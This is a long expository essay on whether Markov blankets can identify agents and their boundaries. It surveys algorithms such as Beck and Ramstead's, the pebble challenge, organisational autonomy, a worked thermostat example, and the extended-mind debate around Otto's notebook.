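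A mouse reaches a fork in a maze and turns towards the smell of cheese, which is equally likely to come from the left or the right. A second later, the nodes for the left arm of the maze describe either a mouse or empty air. If the blanket's inside includes both arms, it always contains some air as well as the mouse, and if it includes only one, the mouse is outside it half the time. Watching which way the mouse goes doesn't help, because the blanket is defined by the probabilities before anyone knows the outcome.

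One could instead give the model a node that represents the mouse wherever it is. Demski objected that this assumes the answer, because anyone who can build such a model has already picked out the mouse.

John Wentworth, who also works on the theory of agents, replied that this notion of a blanket is too narrow. A blanket does not have to consist of nodes in the original graph. It can consist of any variables that do the screening, including ones constructed from many nodes. If T(x, t) is the temperature at place x and time t, and L(t) is the position of the mouse's skin, then

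T(L(t), t)

is the temperature at the skin, wherever the skin is. It is a perfectly good random variable, although no single place in the maze corresponds to it. Demski accepted the point, marked his post "no longer endorsed" and directed readers to Wentworth's comment.

Wentworth still thought that the simplest version of the idea left out information about where the agent is. If the mouse remembers turning left, for example, its memory is evidence that it is now in the left arm. Its current skin temperature may not explain that connection, so a blanket at a single instant would also have to include the mouse's position. A record of all its movements could replace the position if we know where the mouse started.

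The exchange also left open a question about causes. Demski wanted an agent's boundary to have inputs and outputs, which requires saying what would happen if something changed at the boundary. In a causal graph, one can set a node to a new value and work out what follows. Changing a constructed variable may have no single result. Somebody could raise the temperature at the mouse's skin by a degree by warming the air or by moving the mouse to a warmer corner, and the mouse may behave quite differently in the two cases. The constructed variables would need a rule that ties changes in them to definite changes in the maze, and screening alone does not provide one.

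### How Beck and Ramstead search for a moving boundary

Beck and Ramstead offer an algorithm for constructing such variables from data. It takes a recording of many small elements, such as particles or places along a fuse, and labels each one at each moment as outside, boundary or inside. The labels can change, so an object can move or replace its matter.

The algorithm also condenses everything outside into a few numbers η, the boundary into a few numbers b, and the inside into a few numbers μ. Leaving out constant terms, these summaries change from one time step to the next according to

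η′ = A₁η + A₂b + noise

b′ = A₃η + A₄b + A₅μ + noise

μ′ = A₆b + A₇μ + noise

where a prime marks the next step and each A is a table of coefficients. The inside and the outside do not appear in each other's equations, so the model assumes a blanket from the start. What an element's sensors record depends only on the summary that matches its current label. A particle with the label "inside", for example, reflects μ and some noise.

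The labels follow a similar restriction. An element's label can change between outside and boundary, or between boundary and inside, but not directly between outside and inside. A food molecule entering a cell must therefore count as part of the boundary for at least one time step. In the general version of the method, the state of the boundary also affects how likely a label is to change. Beck and Ramstead dropped that dependence in the version they tested to make the calculation manageable.

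Nobody knows the labels, the summaries or the coefficients in advance, so the algorithm estimates them in turn:

1. It starts from an initial guess.
2. Holding the summaries fixed, it works out how probable each label is for every element at every moment, using the whole recording.
3. Holding those label probabilities fixed, it estimates the summaries.
4. It adjusts the coefficients to fit both, and returns to step 2.

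Beck and Ramstead ran 50 rounds of this procedure on each dataset. They scored the result with a lower bound on the log probability that the model gives the recording. This bound is variational free energy with the sign reversed, but it measures how well the analyst's model accounts for the data, so a model of a flame can score well even if the flame itself models nothing.

The preference for simple dynamics comes from the same score. A flexible model spreads its probability over many possible recordings, which leaves less for the one that occurred. Suppose a coin is fair under one model, while under another every bias is equally likely. A particular sequence of ten tosses with five heads has probability 1/1,024 under the first model and 1/2,772 under the second, so the simpler model scores higher. With nine heads, the probability is still 1/1,024 under the first model but 1/110 under the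 second, so the flexible model scores higher. The algorithm similarly keeps an extra number in a summary only if it improves the fit enough to raise the score.

The algorithm does not check every possible labelling. Beck and Ramstead note that even finding fixed blankets belongs to a class of problems with no known method that stays fast as the problem grows. Each run improves a starting guess until it can improve it no further, possibly far from the best labelling. They therefore ran the algorithm at least ten times on each problem and reported the run with the highest score. This is normal practice, but it doesn't guarantee finding the best labelling. If only one run in ten finds it, ten independent runs will all miss it 35% of the time.

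### Four simulations

Beck and Ramstead tried the algorithm on four simulated systems. For three of them, it looked for a single object.

| System | Inside | Boundary | Outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newton's cradle, most common result | moving balls | balls in a collision | nearly stationary balls |
| Newton's cradle, second most common | balls moving on one side | nearly stationary balls | balls moving on the other side |
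| Burning fuse | burning zone | front and back of that zone | burnt and unburnt fuse |
| Lorenz system | periods near one loop | passage between loops | periods near the other loop |

Newton's cradle is a row of hanging balls, here five. When one swings into the row, the ball at the far end swings out. An older method that looks for fixed blankets always picked the middle ball, regardless of how many were moving. The new algorithm usually found one of the two divisions in the table. In the more common one, the moving balls are the object, so the object jumps from one end of the row to the other and consists of different balls each time. For most of the cycle, no ball belongs to the boundary. In the other division, the boundary is the row of nearly stationary balls, and the balls swinging on either side are the object and its environment.

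Beck and Ramstead point out that these divisions match two ways people see the cradle, as a single pendulum or as two interacting sets of balls. They had hoped for such agreement, since they wanted compact divisions that largely fit human intuition. But the two divisions put the boundary in different places, and both seem reasonable, so we cannot use intuition to tell which boundary is the real one.

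The second division also shows that the method does not determine which side of a boundary is the object. The equations for η and μ have the same form, so swapping them gives a model of the same kind. Left and right are equally good candidates for the object, and the same would be true of a bacterium and the pond around it unless something outside the equations distinguished them.

The fuse is the most impressive case, because requiring fixed membership excluded flames. The algorithm was given the fuel, oxygen supply and temperature at each place for 200 simulated fires. In the result Beck and Ramstead display, its "inside" label followed the burning zone along the fuse and disappeared when the flame went out. On some runs it instead labelled the burnt part as the object and the region releasing heat as the boundary. Beck and Ramstead call these solutions "less sensible" and report that they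 also scored lower. This agreement between score and intuition is better evidence for the method than intuition alone.

One detail of the fuse example resembles Wentworth's missing piece. The summary of the inside tracked how much heat the flame released, and the summary of the outside tracked where the flame was, so one would read the flame's location from its environment.

The Lorenz system is a set of chaotic equations whose state circles one loop for a while and then crosses to another. The simulation contains only one moving point, so there are no parts to divide. The algorithm labelled the point as the object when it was near one loop and as the environment when it was near the other. Beck and Ramstead suggest that the algorithm was in effect detecting a change of phase. That may be a useful discovery about the equations, but the resulting "boundary" separates periods of time and doesn't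 enclose anything the way an animal's body encloses its organs.

The last simulation showed a soup of particles gathering into something like a cell, with a nucleus and a membrane that later grows rotating arms. Beck and Ramstead allowed up to 11 objects and restricted each one to encourage compact results. The algorithm used five: the initial disorder, a simple membrane, a complex membrane, a loose nucleus and a tight nucleus. It treated the membrane as a different object when the membrane changed shape. Eight small particles between the nucleus and the membrane also kept switching from one object to another as they moved.

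This describes the stages of the cell's development well, but a biologist would say there was one cell with one membrane throughout. The labels group particles that behave alike at a given time, so following an individual through a change of behaviour, as when a caterpillar becomes a butterfly, requires some further principle of identity.

### Boundaries and short descriptions

Beck and Ramstead say that a good label helps with prediction, generalisation and data compression. Knowing that something is a proton, for example, tells us its charge and mass. They also say that they do not intend to give labelled objects any metaphysical significance.

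Defenders of real boundaries can take some encouragement from this, because not every grouping allows a short description. Random labels for places along the fuse would not help anyone predict the temperature, so the success of the "burning zone" label reflects something about the fuse. The analyst brings the preference for short descriptions but does not decide which groupings allow them.

The shortest description of a whole system may not mention its agents. In a video of a stadium wave, for example, people stand up and sit down in turn, and the simplest account of the movement is a band that travels around the stadium at a steady speed. An algorithm searching for simple dynamics could well label the people standing up as the inside and everyone else as the outside. This would describe the wave well, but thousands of people would pass in and out of the same object, and none of them would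 be identified as individuals.

The shortest description also depends on which models are allowed. Beck and Ramstead assumed linear dynamics, so their model treats any nonlinear effect as noise. With a richer family of models, which they plan to try, a different labelling might score highest. They say the present version divides systems sensibly but isn't reliable for prediction. That leaves a gap in their argument, since prediction was one of the main reasons for caring about the labels. Their argument would be more convincing if the same boundary scored highest under different kinds of model and then predicted what happened in new recordings.

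Possati (2026), in *Design, Cups, and Blankets*, makes the role of preferences explicit by extending Beck and Ramstead's algorithm for product design. He regards the algorithm's lack of guidance as a shortcoming in this setting, because a designer wants the surface that makes a cup work, which may not be the most natural one statistically. His version subtracts a penalty from a boundary's score when the boundary fails to meet the user's requirements, such as a comfortable temperature for the hand.

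He also defines a "gap", the difference in log probability between the best division and the second best when the requirements are left out. If the gap is large, the data determine the boundary. If it is close to zero, a small change in the requirements can move the boundary. In one simulated test, with a cup made of 30 elements, the gap was about 0.17, so the best division was only about 1.2 times as probable as the second best. With the same physical data, the requirements for an espresso cup produced a boundary of ten elements, and those for a travel mug produced one of eight.

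Possati presents these results as an illustration of the theory's consistency, not as empirical support. He takes them to show that requirements can help determine what kind of thing an object is. They can also be taken as a warning, because a bacterium's edge should not move when a biologist's requirements change. A small gap would therefore be a reason to say that the data do not identify an edge.

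Reporting the gap would therefore be useful whenever someone claims to have found a boundary. But Possati's search, like the one it extends, guarantees only a local optimum, so it can miss a strong rival. The gap also doesn't show how far the settings have already narrowed the choice. In the cell simulation, the restrictions that encouraged compact objects were also a requirement, though a less obvious one than requiring a comfortable handle.

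### Rival methods

Other researchers have tried to find agents without first fitting a complete model of the dynamics. Gunnar Zarncke's *Unsupervised Agent Discovery* (2025) starts from unlabelled recordings of many variables. His program groups variables that share a lot of information, then tests whether each group has a blanket, allowing a small leak ε. If the test fails, it sorts the variables into fewer groups and tries again.

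In his simulations, agents that shared resources or otherwise interacted quickly merged into one. This follows from the design, because interaction makes separate groups fail the test, and the program then uses fewer, larger groups. A single group has no outside, so it cannot fail the test. A looser tolerance would keep more agents apart, but the choice of tolerance would then determine the boundaries.

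The program also treated several separate solar panels as one agent because they all responded to sunlight in the same way. Zarncke found this counterintuitive at first but later decided that it made sense. However, a common cause can make things behave alike without making them parts of a whole, as when two strangers open their umbrellas in the rain. Zarncke says the method does not yet find agents in real-world data.

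In *Markov Blanket Discovery via Minimum Cut*, Hallgren proposes a simpler search. He draws a network in which the strength of each link is the information that two variables share, then cuts the network where the total strength of the cut links is lowest. He claims this is the same problem as finding a Markov blanket, but the two sometimes differ. In the earlier example of two coins and a lamp that lights when they match, no two variables share any information, so the network has no links to cut. Yet once the lamp's state is known, each coin determines the other.

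The minimum cut, which severs the least total link strength, can also be trivial. Suppose two tight clusters are connected by three links of strength 0.1 each, and a faulty sensor is connected to one cluster by a single link of strength 0.05. The minimum cut separates the sensor and leaves the two clusters together.

A working draft, *Identifying Agentic Substructures via Causal Emergence and Graph Learning* (2026), proposes first choosing the level of description at which a system's present state has the most informative effect on its next state. It argues that blankets naturally form at that level in systems under selection pressure. This could give a reason to describe an animal in terms of organs instead of molecules. It would still leave a choice between the heart, the heart and lungs, and the whole animal, because all three can be described at the same scale.

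DeepMind (2022) takes an experimental approach instead. Its researchers define agents as systems that adapt their behaviour when the effects of their actions change, and they give algorithms to test for this. Suppose an experimenter rewires a maze so that pressing a lever closes the door to the food instead of opening it. A mouse will learn to stop pressing the lever, while a falling stone will still land on it. Zarncke thinks this approach is promising and says people do much the same when they prod something to see whether it gets out of the way.

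## Does having a Markov blanket make something an agent?

A pebble has a clearer edge than most animals but no aims, so it is a good test of whether a criterion for boundaries also picks out agents. Van Es and Kirchhoff (2021) call this the "pebble challenge" in *Between pebbles and organisms*. They suggest treating the molecules on the pebble's surface as sensory states, the layer just beneath as active states and the rest as internal states. Pressure and heat act on the surface, and the pebble in turn warms the surrounding water or obstructs its flow. By Friston's argument, a pebble that persists then looks as if it is minimising free energy, just as a fish does.

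A comment on the forum post *Understanding Agency through Markov Blankets* replies that a rock's boundary is not very robust. A hammer blow destroys the rock's blanket, while a person hit the same way is injured but still exists. Toughness alone can't explain the difference, because a boulder survives blows that would kill a frog. The comment gives a more promising explanation, which is that people act on the world to keep their internal states within a certain range. For example, a person's body can repair damage such as a cut, which a pebble can't do.

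Friston has suggested two ways to exclude stones. In 2007, he and Klaas Stephan contrasted a stone, which is largely at equilibrium with its surroundings, with a plant, which maintains itself by exchanging matter and energy with them. But as van Es and Kirchhoff point out, some nonliving systems also depend on a constant exchange with their surroundings. Friston's 2019 paper separates "inert" from "active" particles by their information length, which is roughly the variety of states a particle's interior passes through. A pebble scores low, but van Es and Kirchhoff imagine a beach of pebbles, each responding differently to waves and weather. A large enough beach might score as high as a bacterium. They object that the measure gives only a difference of degree. Agency could be a matter of degree, as adulthood is, but a measure of it shouldn't rank a beach alongside a bacterium.

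### Pendulums and riverbanks

In *The Markov blankets of life* (2018), Kirchhoff, Friston and three co-authors write that anything with a blanket can be regarded as "some rudimentary (or possibly sophisticated) 'agent'". They accept that this includes things nobody would call autonomous, so they distinguish two kinds of active inference.

"The Markov blankets of life" illustrates *mere active inference* with two pendulums hanging from a movable beam, like the clocks that Christiaan Huygens saw fall into step in the seventeenth century. The paper treats the beam as the blanket. Once the pendulums swing in time, the state of one reveals the state of the other, and each pendulum "infers" the other only in this sense.

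The pendulums influence each other only through the beam, but they remain dependent when its state is known, so the beam does not screen them from each other. Huygens's clocks settled into swinging in opposite directions, so their pushes on the beam cancelled out and it hardly moved. Someone who knows that the beam is motionless can't tell from this where either pendulum is, but they can tell where one is by looking at the other.

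*Adaptive active inference* requires a system to change how it interacts with its surroundings based on the likely consequences of its actions. To do this, it needs a generative model, which represents how hidden causes produce what it senses, and that model must extend into the future. Kirchhoff and his co-authors describe an animal that can't swim and lives near a river. Some of its ancestors' relatives drowned, and natural selection has left the survivors' descendants expecting that creatures like them are not found in water. The animal therefore chooses actions that it expects to keep it dry.

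Suppose the animal expects to be dry 99% of the time. The surprisal of being dry is then −ln 0.99, or about 0.01, and that of being wet is −ln 0.01, or about 4.6. If walking on a path keeps it dry with probability 0.99, the average surprisal is 0.06. If walking along the bank keeps it dry with probability 0.8, the average is 0.93, so the animal takes the path. Expected free energy, the quantity the theory uses, also favours actions that reduce uncertainty, which this example leaves out.

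On this account, an animal and a pendulum both have Markov blankets, and only the animal's ability to choose actions using a model of the future distinguishes them. A pendulum with that ability would jump from beam to beam, looking for one whose small movements revealed another pendulum. The blanket may still help by separating what the animal controls from what happens to it, but a list of the animal's possible actions would do that too.

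We can also easily attribute a model of the future to something that has none. Physicists can describe a thrown ball as following, out of all possible paths, one that makes a quantity called the action stationary, but nobody concludes that the ball compares paths. To attribute such a model to an animal but not to the ball, we need evidence that the animal has a mechanism that responds to predicted outcomes. That evidence comes from studying how the animal works, not from calculating its Markov blanket.

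The distinction between mere and adaptive active inference also doesn't fit life neatly. Kirchhoff and his co-authors say that adaptive systems work toward a world so predictable that mere active inference is enough. Their example is the sea squirt, which "eats its own brain" once it has attached to a suitable spot. But a settled sea squirt still feeds and repairs itself. If it now performs only mere active inference, as a pendulum does, then adaptive active inference does not distinguish living things from nonliving ones.

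### The "Markov blanket trick"

*The Markov Blanket Trick* (Raja, Valluri and colleagues, 2021) argues that the pendulums and pebbles reveal a problem with the whole approach. Bayesian inference involves a hidden cause, some data and a belief. If we draw a blanket around anything, we can call the outside the hidden cause, the blanket the data and the inside the belief. The vocabulary of inference then applies everywhere, but only because of how we labelled the parts. The paper also argues that active inference presupposes successful perception and action instead of explaining them. An account that starts by listing an animal's sensory states, and what these reveal about the world, has already assumed that the animal's senses work.

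In his reply, Ramstead restates their argument against the free energy principle in three steps:

1. If the principle applies to every system, then every system has a Markov blanket.
2. Some systems do not have a Markov blanket.
3. Therefore, the principle does not apply to every system.

He agrees that the conclusion follows from the premises but rejects the second premise, because he holds that all sufficiently large systems have at least "soft" blankets.

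Even if he is right, this only blocks the objection. To conclude that the principle applies to every system, he also needs the premise that anything with a blanket obeys the principle. Biehl and colleagues dispute that premise.

Ramstead's reply also creates a problem for anyone who wants to use blankets to find agents, because the better it defends the principle, the weaker a blanket becomes as evidence that a system is an agent. Suppose that one large system in a thousand is an agent, and that all agents have blankets. If a tenth of the other systems have them too, then finding a blanket raises the chance that a system is an agent from 0.1% to about 1%. If all the other systems have them, the chance stays at 0.1%.

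A supporter could answer that the principle was never meant to sort agents from other things. Newton's laws apply equally to birds and bricks, and they help to explain flight once we add facts about wings. This defence is reasonable, but a supporter who makes it concedes that the facts which distinguish agents have to come from elsewhere. Unusually good blankets are not enough to distinguish agents either, because Pearson found effective screening around empty patches of his chemical field.

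### Processes that maintain one another

By 2021, Kirchhoff himself had moved to a different criterion. He and van Es call an organism's control over its exchanges with its surroundings a "contingent" feature of autonomy. They take their definition of autonomy from the enactive approach, which explains minds by starting from how living things keep themselves going. In *The Enactive Approach* (2014), Ezequiel Di Paolo and Evan Thompson give two conditions for an autonomous system. It must have operational closure, meaning that each of its processes sustains at least one of the others and is sustained by at least one of the others. It must also be precarious, meaning that its processes would stop without this support.

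To apply the definition, one draws an arrow from each process to the processes it sustains and looks for a loop. In a cell, metabolism produces the membrane, the membrane lets the cell regulate what enters and leaves, and this regulation keeps metabolism supplied. The environment also sustains the loop, but it isn't part of the cell because it doesn't depend on the cell in return. For a pebble, van Es and Kirchhoff consider the flow of water, the hard material around the pebble, the pebble's movement and the wear on its surface. The water moves the pebble, and the water, the hard material and the movement all contribute to the wear. The wear doesn't sustain any of them, so there is no loop and the pebble is not autonomous.

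Randall Beer (2014) studies a very simple system of this kind in *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life*. The Game of Life is a grid of squares that switch on and off according to a fixed rule about their neighbours. A glider is a pattern of five "on" squares that changes shape and, after four steps, reappears one square further along the diagonal. Each arrangement of squares brings about the next, so the glider persists although its squares keep changing. Beer works out which disturbances it can survive.

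A candle flame is a harder case, because the definition seems to count it as autonomous. Its heat vaporises wax, the vapour burns, and the burning produces heat, so each process would stop without the others. Maël Montévil and Matteo Mossio offer a stricter version in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints* (2015). They define a constraint as a structure that guides a process without being used up while the process lasts, as an enzyme guides a reaction, and they require a system's constraints to depend on one another for their production. The flame fails this requirement because it does not make its wick, whereas a cell makes its own enzymes and membrane.

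Kathryn Nave's *A Drive to Survive* (2025) criticises the free energy principle by drawing on the difference between stable machines and living things. A clock is still a clock when it stops, but an organism dies because it has to keep rebuilding its structure. The slime mould *Dictyostelium*, for example, replaces its entire cell membrane in an estimated four to ten minutes. A Markov blanket can describe how the membrane limits what passes between the inside and outside of the cell, but not how the cell makes the membrane.

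Van Es and Kirchhoff try to express autonomy in terms of Markov blankets by giving one to each process and another to the whole network. They find that this captures only part of the idea. A beach is also a blanketed whole made of blanketed pebbles. Statistical coupling doesn't distinguish a process that sustains another from one that inhibits it, although feeding a cell is very different from poisoning it. Their translation also implies that if one process stops, the processes that rely on it receive highly improbable inputs and stop too, until the whole network fails. But real organisms often have backups. A person can live with one kidney, for example.

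*A Matter of Time* develops the organisational view further. In it, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) separate four properties that they think people often confuse:

- Autonomy is the ability of a system to regenerate the constraints it depends on while taking in matter and energy.
- Goal-directedness is activity that tends to keep the system viable.
- Agency begins when the system anticipates possible futures and changes its interaction with its surroundings accordingly.
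- Open-endedness is the ability to rebuild the norms and the means of sensing and acting that define what the system can do in future.

Their definition of agency resembles adaptive active inference, since both involve anticipation, but they ground it in an organism that produces itself. They keep Markov blankets and active inference only as "derived modeling tools" for use once the system's organisation is known. Grounding agency in self-production also lets them explain whose goals are at stake, because an organism's norms come from its own need to continue existing, while a thermostat's target temperature comes from a user or a designer.

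The proposed signs of each property are provisional and meant for future experiments, so the theory still needs testing. Tying agency to self-production also raises a philosophical worry. We can imagine a being that makes plans, keeps promises and changes its mind, but whose parts never wear out. It would not be precarious, yet it would be strange to deny that it acts for reasons. Self-production may explain how agents first arose even if not every agent needs it.

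### Three formal alternatives

Like the organisational view, the blanket approach requires detailed knowledge of how a system works. In a commentary on Bruineberg and colleagues, Wiktor Rorot and three co-authors (2022) object that the methods then used in the free energy literature to find blankets need the equations for the system's dynamics from the start. Someone who has those equations already knows most of what they could learn from a blanket. Other researchers have proposed formal criteria that start from different information.

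Rosas and colleagues need only a recording of two parts of a system, X and Y. From it they build a "causal blanket" out of their compact summaries of the past. The sensory part, S, can replace Y's past without making X's next state any harder to predict:

P(next X | past of X, past of Y) = P(next X | past of X, S)

The active part likewise replaces X's past when predicting Y. The method doesn't require a steady state. But Rosas and his co-authors prove that every pair of processes has a causal blanket, so having one can't distinguish agents from other things. The two summaries describe some interactions better than others, depending on how far the joint behaviour of X and Y goes beyond what the parts do separately. The analyst also has to choose X and Y in advance.

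David Krakauer and colleagues (2020), in *The information theory of individuality*, propose that individuals are things that carry information from their past into their future. They measure how much the present states of a candidate X and its surroundings Y reveal about the candidate's next state, X′. This total can be divided in two ways:

I(X′; X, Y) = I(X′; X) + I(X′; Y | X) = I(X′; Y) + I(X′; X | Y)

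Here I is mutual information. The three terms that matter correspond to three kinds of individuality. In the organismal kind, the candidate's present state predicts its future state, so I(X′; X) is high. In the colonial kind, the candidate's present state adds to what the surroundings already predict, so I(X′; X | Y) is high. In the driven kind, the surroundings supply most of the information about the candidate's future state, so I(X′; Y | X) is high. To calculate these quantities, one needs a division into X and Y and the probabilities of successive states. One can repeat the calculation for many divisions and compare the scores.

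A third proposal, from DeepMind's *Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022), is to test whether a system adapts when the effects of its actions change. The method pairs each variable with a "mechanism" variable, which represents the rule that links it to its causes. An experimenter changes one rule at a time and checks whether the others change in response. If changing a lever's effects changes the rule by which a mouse presses it, the lever press is a decision. To find out what the mouse wants, the experimenter also removes a variable's effects on everything else. If the mouse still adapts to changes in how that variable comes about, it cares about the variable for its own sake. The method requires a list of variables and the ability to intervene on them.

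### A thermostat in a room

A simple thermostat is a common test case. It registers the temperature of a room as cold, medium or warm. It sets the heating to "on" for the next step if the room is cold, sets it to "off" if the room is warm, and leaves the setting unchanged if the temperature is medium. While the heating is on, the room has a 50% chance at each step of getting one level warmer, until it is warm. While the heating is off, the room has the same chance of getting one level colder, until it is cold.

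| Criterion | What the analyst must supply | Result for the thermostat |
|---|---|---|
| Path blanket | variables, their influences and their noise | has one, and so does the room |
| Adaptive active inference | evidence that it compares future outcomes | fails |
| Organisational closure | a map of what produces and maintains what | fails |
| Causal blanket | a recording, divided into two parts | has one, and so does the room |
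| Informational individuality | the same division, with probabilities | 0.28 bits (organismal) |
| Discovery by intervention | variables and experiments on them | fails, unless it includes its designer |

For the path blanket, we can treat the switch as the inside, the thermometer and heater as the blanket, and the air as the outside. The air drives the thermometer, which drives the switch, which drives the heater, which warms the air. Neither the thermometer nor the heater takes input from both sides, so if their sources of noise are independent, the blanket is exact. But the same two parts are also the air's blanket. If we swap the inside and outside labels, the heater becomes the air's sensor and the thermometer becomes its means of acting on the switch.

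The thermostat does not compare possible futures, so it fails the test for adaptive active inference. A more advanced controller might use the weather forecast to predict the results of several heating schedules and choose the one that keeps the room closest to its target temperature. It would pass the test, even though a customer set the target.

The organisational test gives the same answer for both devices. Heating, cooling and switching form a loop in which each depends on the others, so the looser definition could count the devices as agents. The stricter one excludes them because the thermometer and the switch don't need the loop to produce them, and would still be on the wall if nobody used the heating for a year.

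The sensory part of the thermostat's causal blanket records only which of the three temperature levels the room is at. It doesn't distinguish a room at 25 °C from one at 30 °C if both count as warm. This usefully describes what the thermostat responds to, but the method would produce the same kind of summary for two rivers that flow into each other's lakes.

By Krakauer's measures, the thermostat's setting carries 0.28 bits of information about its next setting, because in the long run the heating keeps its present setting in four steps out of five. The driven measure is larger, at 0.72 bits, because the room's temperature determines when the setting changes. If we treat the room as the individual instead, its temperature carries 0.42 bits about its own next state, more than the thermostat's setting does. This comparison is not quite fair, because the room has three possible states and the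 thermostat only two. As a share of each one's total uncertainty, the figures are 27% for the room and 28% for the thermostat. A stone with one of eight equally likely inscriptions scores higher than both, at three bits, because this measure captures persistence and the inscription stays the same from one day to the next.

Intervention separates the thermostat from an agent more clearly. Suppose an electrician replaces the heater with an air conditioner, so that "on" now cools the room. The thermostat still switches on when the room is cold, and the room stays cold. It hasn't adapted, so it isn't an agent by Kenton's definition. Its designer, however, would have reversed the rule if "on" had meant cooling from the start, so the designer and thermostat together do adapt. Similarly, a bacterium's responses may be fixed within its lifetime but change over generations by natural selection. Whether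 either system counts as an agent depends on whether the experimenter includes the process that produced it as part of the system.

Suppose an ordinary thermostat follows a fixed rule, and a second thermostat learns the same rule by trying out its switch. Once the second has learned, a recording of the temperature and the heating would look the same for both, so no blanket or information measure calculated from that recording could tell them apart. Replacing the heater with an air conditioner would reveal the difference, because only the second thermostat would learn to reverse its rule. *Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing* makes the related argument that loose definitions of blankets obscure the difference between learning from observation and learning from intervention.

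Kenton's method has the opposite limitation. It can identify the switch setting as a decision and the temperature as the second thermostat's objective. But it works with variables already chosen by someone, and it does not determine whether the thermometer, the heater or the wires between them are part of the agent.

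## Can Markov blankets say where a person or a group ends?

Where a person ends matters to doctors, lawyers and philosophers. Philosophers often discuss the question using Otto, a character Andy Clark and David Chalmers introduced in 1998. Otto has mild Alzheimer's disease and keeps the facts he needs in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address that another person would remember. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook entry is one of Otto's beliefs, so his mind extends beyond his body. Critics say that Otto only has beliefs about the notebook. Both sides have since used Markov blankets to support their views.

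### Hohwy's sealed mind

Jakob Hohwy (2016), in *The self-evidencing brain*, puts the notebook outside Otto's mind. He assumes that all brains do is reduce the error between the sensory input they predict and the input they receive. He compares this to explaining a footprint in the snow. A burglar would explain the footprint, and the footprint is in turn evidence of a burglar. But if somebody suggests that hoaxers made it, you need independent evidence to answer them, because your belief in the burglar rests on the footprint.

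A brain can't get independent evidence, because all its evidence comes through the senses. Hohwy calls the limit of this evidence the "evidentiary boundary" and identifies it with a Markov blanket. The brain can only infer what lies beyond it. He concludes that the mind begins at the sensory receptors and ends mainly in the spinal cord, where the brain delivers its predictions about movement. On this view, Otto's hands and notebook are both outside his mind. Hohwy also accepts that such a mind can't rule out an evil scientist who fakes all its input.

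In *How to Entrain Your Evil Demon* (2017), Hohwy considers whether action could settle doubts about the outside world, since someone who doubts that a cup is there can reach for it. He argues that a demon could still fake the feel of the cup, although it would then have to respond to everything the person does. He takes much the same view in *The Self-Evidencing Agent* (2026), which describes the mind as "blanketed behind our sensory organs".

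His argument has three premises: brains only minimise prediction error, anything that does this from behind a boundary has to infer what lies beyond it, and the boundary runs along the senses. The threat of an evil scientist applies wherever the boundary runs. If it enclosed both Otto and his notebook, the pair still couldn't check its evidence from outside. Knowing that a mind has to infer what lies beyond its boundary therefore doesn't help us find the boundary, so the third premise needs its own support.

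Hohwy supports it by pointing out that people have to model the things they use. To pick up her phone, a woman needs a model of the phone, of the things in the drawer that may hide it, and of her own fingers. He infers that all of these are hidden causes beyond the boundary. But he also says that the brain has beliefs about itself and is itself a hidden cause, so having to model something doesn't put it outside the boundary. Someone who knows that she is bad at remembering names, for example, has a model of her own memory, which is still part of her mind.

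### Clark's movable boundaries

Hohwy has three further objections to including the notebook, though he doesn't consider them conclusive. Clark (2017) answers each in *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket*.

One objection to counting a notebook as part of a person's mind is that it doesn't exchange predictions and errors with the brain. Clark imagines aliens whose brains store some memories as exact images, which stay inert until the alien retrieves them. He thinks we would count these images as part of the alien's mind although they predict nothing, and that only prejudice stops us from counting a notebook that does the same job outside the skull. He adds that some birds swallow stones to grind their food, and these stones help keep the birds alive although they are inert. The aliens are the better example, because oxygen also helps keep a bird alive and nobody thinks that all the oxygen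 around a bird is part of it.

Hohwy also objects that a boundary has to work in the long run. A man with a gun may deal well with a tiger, but over a lifetime the system that minimises prediction error is most likely the ordinary organism. Clark replies that some organisms have no lasting boundary either. A caterpillar that crawls and eats leaves becomes a butterfly that flies and drinks nectar, and no single blanket survives the change. He therefore identifies a living thing with a process that keeps rebuilding its boundaries, and he thinks people do something similar when they learn to use tools. The caterpillar shows that an individual can outlast any one of its boundaries. But it doesn't show that a tool is ever inside one of them, because an organism can depend on something, as the caterpillar depends on leaves, without that thing being part of it.

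The remaining objection is that counting the notebook as part of Otto's mind gives his body too many agents. His brain represents the notebook as external, so there would have to be two overlapping systems, each gathering evidence for its own existence. Clark compares the notebook to a woman's spectacles, which are inside the limits of her senses when she wears them and outside when she loses them. She remains one agent because an agent is not identical with what any one blanket encloses. This avoids doubling the agents, but it weakens blankets as a criterion, because finding a blanket is then not enough to find the agent.

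Clark describes an experiment in which researchers used Botox to stiffen people's faces and found that they then read emotional sentences more slowly. This raises the question of whether a facial expression is part of a reader's thinking or only an input to it. Clark says that asking which side of a blanket the expression is on "goes no way at all towards providing an answer", because a body contains many blankets. He thinks the investigator's interests determine which of them to emphasise.

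### A criterion for extended minds

In *How to determine the boundaries of the mind*, Kirchhoff and Kiverstein (2021) propose a more precise criterion, which could put the notebook inside the mind. They begin with the common-sense idea that perception and action are the boundaries of the mind. Chalmers thought this idea was the hardest challenge for anyone who believes that consciousness extends beyond the body. Their post *The Markov Blanketed Mind* quotes him as saying "what precedes perception and what follows action is not truly mental".

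Kirchhoff and Kiverstein keep the idea but define perception and action by the sensory and active states of a blanket, not by eyes and muscles. They hold that blankets are nested and can shift as people learn new ways of perceiving and acting. On their view, an object outside the body can belong to a mind if it lies inside the blanket of a system that approximates Bayesian inference. They concede that Otto's notebook does not compute prediction errors, but argue that Otto and the notebook together may approximate Bayesian inference in another way.

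Their conclusion depends on the premise that the pair does the inferring. Hohwy instead proposes that Otto's brain expects information from the notebook to be unusually reliable, so it favours plans that involve looking things up. Otto reads the address and goes to the museum on either account, and the mathematics fits both because there is a blanket around Otto and a wider one around Otto and the notebook. The proposed criterion may also be too broad. Free energy theorists say that one swinging pendulum "infers" another, and if inference requires no more than that, Otto and his umbrella could meet it too.

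In *Extended predictive minds*, Facchin believes that minds extend beyond the organism, but he argues that Markov blankets can't settle the question for either side. If a blanket marks the edge of an organism, using it to locate the mind assumes that minds stop where organisms do, which is the point in dispute. If blankets are nested, choosing among them requires another criterion, and that criterion settles the dispute. Explanatory interests are unsuitable as that criterion, because a scientist who studies only the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, doesn't show that the mind is only a hippocampus.

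Some things in a blanket make strange boundaries, like the doctor's hammer in the knee-jerk example. Facchin's example is a model of depression in which a person's divorce could be part of the blanket around their mind. He adds that blankets make it trivially true that minds never extend. If a mind is by definition whatever lies inside its blanket, then counting the notebook as part of Otto's mind just moves the blanket outwards.

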